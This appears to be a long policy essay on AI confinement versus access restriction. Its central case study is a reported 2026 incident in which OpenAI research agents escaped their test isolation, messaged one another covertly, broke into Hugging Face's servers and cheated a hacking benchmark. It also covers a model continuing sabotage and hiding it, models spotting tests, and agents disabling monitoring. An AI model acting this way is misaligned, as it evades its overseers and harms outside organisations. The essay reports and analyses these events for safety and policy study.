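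Tests can also mislead because a model that recognises one may behave better in it than it does at work. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. For these reasons, Verma and Tkeshelashvili want developers to release models in stages, watch them continuously and keep renewing their permission to operate, instead of relying on a single test before release.

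They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested whether Mythos Preview would sabotage research. The model did not do so spontaneously. When testers gave it a record in which the sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors and usually tried to hide it. The test situation was rather artificial, though agents do take over unfinished work from other agents.

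Their criticism of the mountain guide comparison is less convincing. They object that it makes the software sound like a person and the danger like something climbers choose, when people are more like passengers on an aircraft that the AI keeps in the air. That is a fair point about consent, but it does not affect Anthropic's reasoning that a more capable system can be safer on each task and more dangerous overall.

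The concern about misuse was also justified. The model could write working attacks, and strangers reportedly got access to it on the day it was announced. Anthropic's choice of customers was not enough to contain the danger.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Three months later, in July, OpenAI models broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to Internal Model 1 (IM1), a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of about the same size, played a smaller part.

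The agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI had given them a very difficult hacking test. Many agents worked on separate tasks, and each was supposed to be alone and have no internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not find an answer kept trying, and some began to look for solutions on other companies' computers.

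Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating. They continued because they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do. Booth's July article reported that the material taken from Hugging Face had helped the models score higher, but OpenAI's later investigation found that the effort had not improved their scores.

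The warning signs went back to 12 May, when, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a place where it was not supposed to communicate. Later that month an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the managers who responded did not know the significance of what the team had seen. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were online again.

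Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. Some private test material ended up in a public dataset. The agents then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

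Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. An OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. Investigators connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It said the events had not affected its customers' data or the operation of its products. The damage was small compared with what the same access might have caused at a hospital or a power company.

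Some agents refused to take part and described the activity as unethical in their written reasoning. Another noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and agents argued over particular tactics. One stopped because it recognised that its task did not cover a real company's systems, then went ahead when an agent it did not know posted "GO". Training had evidently given the agents some sense of the limits, but a message from another agent could override it.

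### Why restricting access did not help

Access restriction had worked as intended, since outsiders could not use IM1, but it could not have stopped the attack because no person had ordered one. Keeping the model inside the company may also have left it with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for "Critical" models, so it might not have required any for a strong research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

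OpenAI ran the tests without the protections it gives its public products. When it later ran similar tests with its public chatbot's instructions and supporting software, it found that the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had also built software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It already used this software on much of its training and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI believes the version it was running in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

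The second finding slightly overstates the monitor's ability, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using knowledge of what these agents did. Still, the team that saw the first signs in May did so without that knowledge. Nobody passed its observations to the people who needed them, so better communication might have been enough.

People disagree about what to call the incident. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", while observers told Booth that it was the first real case of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. The incident does not meet that definition, because OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined IM1's weights. But OpenAI took more than a week to find out what the agents were doing, and it could not stop them until then.

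There had been other cases. The day before OpenAI admitted its role, it had described a different model, used by its own staff, that kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. When OpenAI replayed some of that model's work with new monitoring, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It still missed some cases, which OpenAI judged minor. These included the model connecting, without a good reason, to some of its user's other machines and trying to connect to other employees' machines. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening for some time, and that nobody could patch everything a creative AI might try.

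### Training without the live internet

OpenAI responded by confining its own models again, decades after the first proposals for AI boxes. It suspended reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported on 19 August that the largest planned run was still on hold, and that many other jobs could not restart until their environments met higher standards. Part of the reason was that OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might be capable of critical cyberattacks.

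OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Software inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false or pause the work. This total of an hour is far better than eight days, but an agent can still do a great deal in that time. The system adds about 20% to the computation needed for whatever it watches.

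The new barriers failed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training found a mistake in the network's settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the resulting policy on 23 October, under which OpenAI would no longer let its frontier models use the live internet during training. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the rule will stay until OpenAI's safeguards are good enough to justify wider access. The limits on an agent must also now hold when the agent is trying to get around them. In 2023 Anthropic had judged that its next class of models probably could not beat even simple security. OpenAI now designs its training environments for models that might be able to defeat security measures,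 and its own tests of these environments uncovered previously unknown software flaws.

Models still need to learn how to use websites. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam describes OpenAI's substitute for the live web, Offline World, as a large store of saved web pages. A model can search them and practise using web applications without contacting a real server. Offline World resembles the simulated worlds that Chalmers proposed for AI, except that it contains a great deal of information about people, which Chalmers wanted to keep out. Madhyamam also reports that Anthropic temporarily removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations after its models had interacted with outside websites without permission.

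In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and public release. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that OpenAI no longer thinks sandboxes alone can contain its most capable models. The company has added a "control room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop is built into the computers that run the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team setting up its own.

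The ban on live internet access covers training. Once OpenAI begins to use a model internally, staff may give it broader internet access and access to the company's chat system, code and internal infrastructure. An isolated model can't do much to help with research, so OpenAI faces the old trade-off between safety and usefulness. When it gives a model more access, it relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring, the safeguards that are hardest to verify, in the situation that Apollo worried about in 2025. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

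OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called for written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

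### Outside checks

A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it persuasive. In October, METR independently reviewed a similar argument, the part of Anthropic's risk report about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from this source was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

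That is an uncomfortable basis for a low estimate, since every new model weakens it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR had also seen examples, left out of the public version by Anthropic, suggesting that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but rejected much of the support for it, which is part of what makes the review valuable.

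OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organisations study its unreleased models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They may see training data, source code and monitoring systems when an assessment requires it. A six-person Apollo team will spend four months on questions including whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developer during internal use.

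thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but pointed out that Sam Altman had promised in September to give outsiders the same access as employees, and that this fell short. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the removals affect its conclusions. All four projects study the models or the safeguards around them, so they are unlikely to reveal an executive who is using a model for private ends.

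### Anthropic's two pauses

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced measures at Anthropic that deal with users and models separately. To prevent misuse, Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters improved. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks to work on security and alignment, while smaller research projects continued. The two pauses can end at different times, because better filters would not make the next model safer for Anthropic's own staff to use.

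As a third measure, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model internally for research into making AI more capable. Staff will have that time to look for problems before the model helps build its successors, compared with the 24 hours they had with Mythos Preview. Two weeks may still be too short to find problems that appear only in long tasks, or to find them in a model that recognises when it is being tested.

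Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The median estimate from forecasters at the AI Futures Project was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If so, its main value lies in the protections Anthropic builds during the weeks of delay. OpenAI had already complained that such pauses were costly when a company could not tell whether its competitors were taking similar care. The Greek site InfoCom reports that OpenAI responded to Amodei's announcement by proposing shared safety standards, without settling who would enforce them.

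### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, explicitly including those from models that only their own staff use. They must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

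Both laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, an incident counts only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face intrusion was far below that threshold, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose it. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and that the final text was weaker after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Booth also found no law governing the security of internal deployments.

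A higher threshold spares officials from reading about every minor failure, but they may then hear nothing about the small incidents that come before a large one, such as the messages OpenAI's team saw in May.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assessing the risk of loss of control throughout a model's life. They also commit to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights, within five days. The law behind the code mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is less certain to apply to a research model like IM1, which OpenAI never meant to sell. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules. The framework was in place when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

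On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires the damage to reach $1 billion. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as saying that the intrusion was one of 80 known incidents and resulted from a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Bonta has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it earned from the risky ones.

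## Why the emphasis moved, and whether it really did

In 2026, OpenAI cut off live internet access for its models in training, a precaution that early writers on AI boxing would have considered obvious. In the years between, developers had put more visible effort into restricting people than into confining models. Five explanations for this are worth testing. They are compatible, so a counterexample to one shows only that it is incomplete.

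### Weak agents and useful advisers

Perhaps developers dealt with whichever danger was more immediate. A language model of 2020 could draft a fraudulent email for a criminal, but it couldn't break out of a server. If so, they would have given confinement little attention while models only produced text, and more once models could carry out long tasks by themselves.

The timing fits fairly well. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, discussed how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability or better across most kinds of work. They thought research at the time needed only "light" containment, which would be about as much trouble for a developer as adopting a new software library. They expected this to become inadequate once people worked on systems that had shown they could improve themselves. In 2023 Anthropic still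 judged that its next class of models probably couldn't beat simple security. Confinement became prominent again in 2026, when models under test broke into real companies' computers.

The years before 2020 fit this explanation less well. Sutskever in 2016 and Soares in 2018 wanted to keep research from people who might build an unsafe machine, when no language model could yet give much useful advice. Some of the earliest limits on access were therefore precautions against the machine. OpenAI then withheld GPT-2 for fear of spammers and found no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. Developers were restricting people before either unsafe machines or human misuse was a near danger.

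AI systems' abilities alone did not bring back confinement either. OpenAI staff saw agents evading their limits in May 2026, but the company strengthened its barriers only after the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

### Giving up on the box

Vinge had called confinement impractical, Chalmers had called a leakproof box impossible or pointless, and Yudkowsky had talked his way out in three of five games. If safety researchers concluded that boxes were hopeless and stopped asking for them, developers would have felt little pressure to build any.

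The online forums where people argued about Yudkowsky's games offer some support for this. A common reply to anyone who suggested boxing was that nobody can box an AI smarter than themselves. Some participants later recalled that the community had mostly stopped discussing boxes, and so had not objected when companies gave their models access to the web. Others disputed this. They remembered people agreeing that a box would not hold for long, but not that it was useless for gaining a few months.

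The published work is closer to the second recollection. Babcock and colleagues objected in 2016 that earlier proposals seemed "too burdensome to be implemented by competitive AGI projects". They looked for less burdensome barriers and published again the next year. From 2023 onwards, researchers continued to work on ways to limit untrusted models inside laboratories.

Pessimism about confinement may explain some of the silence about it, but it also doesn't explain why developers turned to vetting customers. Someone who thinks no barrier can hold a superintelligence has reason to work on its goals instead, or to keep other people from building one. MIRI did both, and neither involves deciding which hospitals may use a hacking tool.

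### What a developer can measure

A developer can ask a model to attack a known software flaw and see whether the attack works. Finding out whether the model would deceive its developer is harder, because the model may detect the test. Babcock and colleagues also pointed out that a test to determine whether a machine is safe to test may itself be unsafe. If ease of measurement drove the change, we would expect companies to have made firm rules for the dangers they could measure and postponed rules for the others.

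OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) required a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy before the company would track it. OpenAI said it had mature tests for the three categories it tracked. It left other abilities for further research, including self-replication, acting independently for long periods, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). A model could do all of these without a malicious user.

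But measurability explains OpenAI's list better than a preference for misuse does, because the dangers OpenAI could measure were not quite the same as the dangers from people. It tracked AI self-improvement, which could be dangerous without anyone misusing it. It left nuclear and radiological weapons for further research, although the obvious worry is that someone will try to get one. And it moved persuasion out of the framework, to handle it through rules against uses such as political campaigning.

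What people can measure also depends on which tests they have developed. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts tests from July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm from any of the actions. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the 8% is not a failure rate for ordinary products. But the tests did measure what agents do without instructions, which companies had found difficult. Weaker models might not have taken any such actions, so it is hard to tell whether the emphasis moved because tests improved or because agents had previously been too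 weak.

Misuse was also easier to regulate, because laws already governed what people may do. The US government could use an existing export law to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's models, whereas California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Protecting revenue

Hosting a model lets a company charge for every use and keep the weights from its competitors. A company that cared only about revenue would therefore host even a harmless model, and would resist any safeguard that reduced its sales.

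Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-3 was "partly motivated by commercial factors". The structured access controls he describes, which stop users from altering or copying a model, also stop a competitor from reproducing the product.

Revenue may also have discouraged confinement. Customers pay for agents that can run code and use websites, and a developer gets less research out of an isolated model. It usually gives up much less by turning away a few dangerous customers. A company could therefore be sincere about safety and still find it easier to restrict people than to restrict its models.

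Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public is a counterexample to the commercial explanation, since the company gave up sales. A cynic could answer that scarcity made the model famous and let Anthropic choose its customers. That wouldn't explain why OpenAI paused training and evaluation, which InfoCom says the company described as having a competitive cost. This is OpenAI's own account, but idle training runs plainly bring in no money. Revenue can't explain MIRI's secrecy either, because MIRI had no product. The commercial motive explains why hosting is popular much better than it explains which requests hosts refuse.

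### Governments and human enemies

Governments already had police, intelligence agencies and armies to deal with hostile people, but nothing comparable for a machine that exceeds its instructions. If this affected their priorities, official bodies would probably have come to describe AI risk mainly in terms of criminals and foreign states, and done less about misalignment.

Two renamings in 2025 seem to bear this out. On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom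 of speech. Kyle promised protection from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". But he also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

The American change was sharper. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess American adversaries' AI systems, and help resist burdensome foreign regulation. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, criticised the institute's earlier work more directly. FedScoop's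 *Kratsios* quotes him as saying that "we kind of lost our way" by using the institute to run "x-risk evals", or tests for threats to humanity's existence.

CAISI then compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, which Lutnick called an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were also, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. These useful findings both concern how a model responds to a hostile person.

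Critics objected to the renamings for different reasons. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, thought the American centre would serve industry and hear less from academics and civil society, a trend she said had begun under the previous administration, when a planned working group on society and technology became one on safety and security. Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, feared that superficial checks in the name of security would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the American change as the same core mission under a new name.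 Carvao's complaint comes closest to the question of confinement, while Oduro and Khlaaf were more concerned with who would be consulted and how independent the tests would be.

The institutes' later actions only partly fit the explanation. Ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The British institute later tested whether Mythos Preview would sabotage research, and counted the unauthorised actions of July 2026.

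The American centre, CAISI, lost influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The White House had removed CAISI's new head four days into the job. Officials, including the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A government that saw AI mainly as a matter of national security might well do this. Yet the British institute, which had "security" in its name, grew stronger and kept studying misaligned behaviour.

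The best American counterexample came on 16 October 2026, when NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for developers that train and test AI agents. CAISI, renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, helped write them, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their new term, "control incident", as a significant action by an agent that nobody instructed and that breaches its operator's limits. A control incident originates in the AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies do not count the result as a control incident, because somebody instructed it.

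The agencies give developers advice that applies even without a human attacker. They say developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their confinement, keep agents away from the software that monitors them, and confirm that containment works before restarting a halted run.

Governments also got involved too late to have started the change. OpenAI was already approving GPT-3's customers one by one in 2020, and neither institute existed before 2023.

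### A new community beside the old one

One can accept most of this and still deny that the emphasis reversed. On this view, people who feared a hostile machine kept writing about confinement, and nobody persuaded them to worry about hackers instead. Companies then acquired customers, valuable weights and competitors, and hired people to deal with the resulting problems. The average concern shifted because these new people joined the field.

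Yampolskiy's career supports this view. He designed a confinement protocol in 2011, worked on containment in 2016 and 2017, and argued in 2020 that advanced AI could not be fully controlled. In 2018 he also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, apparently without giving up either concern. Computer scientists had already worked on confinement and access control at the same time in the 1970s.

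Five documents show how the named adversary changed.

| Document | Adversary | What the barrier keeps in or out | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking inside the box*, 2012 | A superintelligent oracle | Keeps in the AI and any influence beyond its answers | The oracle's human controllers |
| Babcock and colleagues, 2016 | An AGI under test | Keeps in the AI, its copies and its unauthorised messages | The research team |
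| Shevlane, 2022 | Users, malicious or careless | Keeps users from harmful uses and from altering the model | The developer, perhaps under outside rules |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Thieves, misusers and an escaping model | Keeps in the weights; keeps out harmful uses | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's statement, November 2026 | The model during research; users as well after release | Keeps research models in sandboxes; keeps out misuse | OpenAI |

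Five hand-picked texts can illustrate a trend but not measure it. Choosing *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* from 2018 and the Guillotine design from 2025 could illustrate the opposite trend. To measure the change, a researcher would need to do something like collect every safety policy from a fixed group of organisations and count the adversaries in each by the same rules.

If newcomers account for the whole shift, as the continuity view holds, an organisation should not change its own emphasis much. But Anthropic stopped treating theft and escape as one problem, then later brought them partly back together. OpenAI moved from Sutskever's worry about an unsafe machine in 2016 to the worries about misuse that led it to withhold GPT-2's weights in 2019.

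The two communities weren't entirely separate. *Thinking inside the box* and Shevlane's *Structured Access* both came from the University of Oxford, ten years apart. Shevlane wanted to prevent harm whether or not the user intended it, and expected developers to build models aligned with human values before deciding how to share them.

The confinement work shows more continuity than the phrase "hostile superintelligence" suggests. The main example in *The AGI Containment Problem* is an AI trained to get a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the game can store. A capable AI might find the same bugs. It might then discover that the computer running the game can record a larger number, break into that computer to get it, and from there learn that the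 internet exists.

This AI isn't hostile to anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents looked for help on another company's servers to get a good result on a test, which makes them much more like the Mario player than Vinge's prisoner. The return of confinement therefore took up a concern that people had held for at least ten years. "Inversion" is too strong a word for the field as a whole, but it better describes what happened for a few years inside the companies, which operated the barriers.

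### Sound priorities or neglect

When Lutnick reorganised the American institute, his department wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The best support for that choice comes from METR, which has no incentive to play down misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026, mainly because their abilities were limited. Models were far less capable in 2020. A developer that spent the years in between building heavy containment would have been guarding against escapes that its models were incapable of, while criminals were already getting help from models with writing. Restricting access also gave developers logs, account controls and guarded weights, some of which are useful against a misaligned model.

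White House advisers, including David Sacks, warned in June 2026 that overzealous testing of models could slow deployment and hinder innovation. This objection is even stronger against confining models that pose little danger.

The best argument that confinement has been neglected is that it takes a long time to build well, which holds even if the machine was never the nearer danger. Babcock and colleagues made this argument in 2016, when they thought a worrying AGI could be decades away. Software needs years of inspection before anyone should trust it with safety, and they wanted researchers to have time to make mistakes. They also warned that the first system with human-level ability might emerge unexpectedly from an experiment that had a narrower purpose and lacked suitable safeguards.

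Their requirement that a container keep simultaneous experiments from communicating with one another now looks especially apt, because ten years later OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages weeks before they reached Hugging Face. In 2026, Verma and Tkeshelashvili made a related complaint that policymakers had treated Mythos Preview only as a hacking tool and overlooked how the model behaved.

OpenAI's leaders have since described the original danger in terms Good or Vinge would have recognised. In September the company discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. OpenAI feared that AI might otherwise advance faster than people could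 understand or supervise.

Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went further in a post that InfoCom reported on 1 December. They argued that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. They proposed a shared limit on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety techniques became more trusted. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a set threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would concern whether people could still monitor the model, because OpenAI had found monitoring harder as models improved.

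Altman and Brockman can believe, without contradiction, that misuse was the more urgent danger in 2020 and that loss of control has become more urgent since, so these statements aren't an admission that the earlier priorities were wrong. Both men also have a commercial interest in limits that bind their competitors.

The case for putting misusers first is strong for the years when models could only answer questions, but much weaker for 2026, when developers were running agents for long periods on difficult hacking tests. OpenAI already had monitoring software that it could have used on those tests without taking anyone off misuse work. The version it later adopted needs extra computation, but that is a small burden compared with halting training for weeks.
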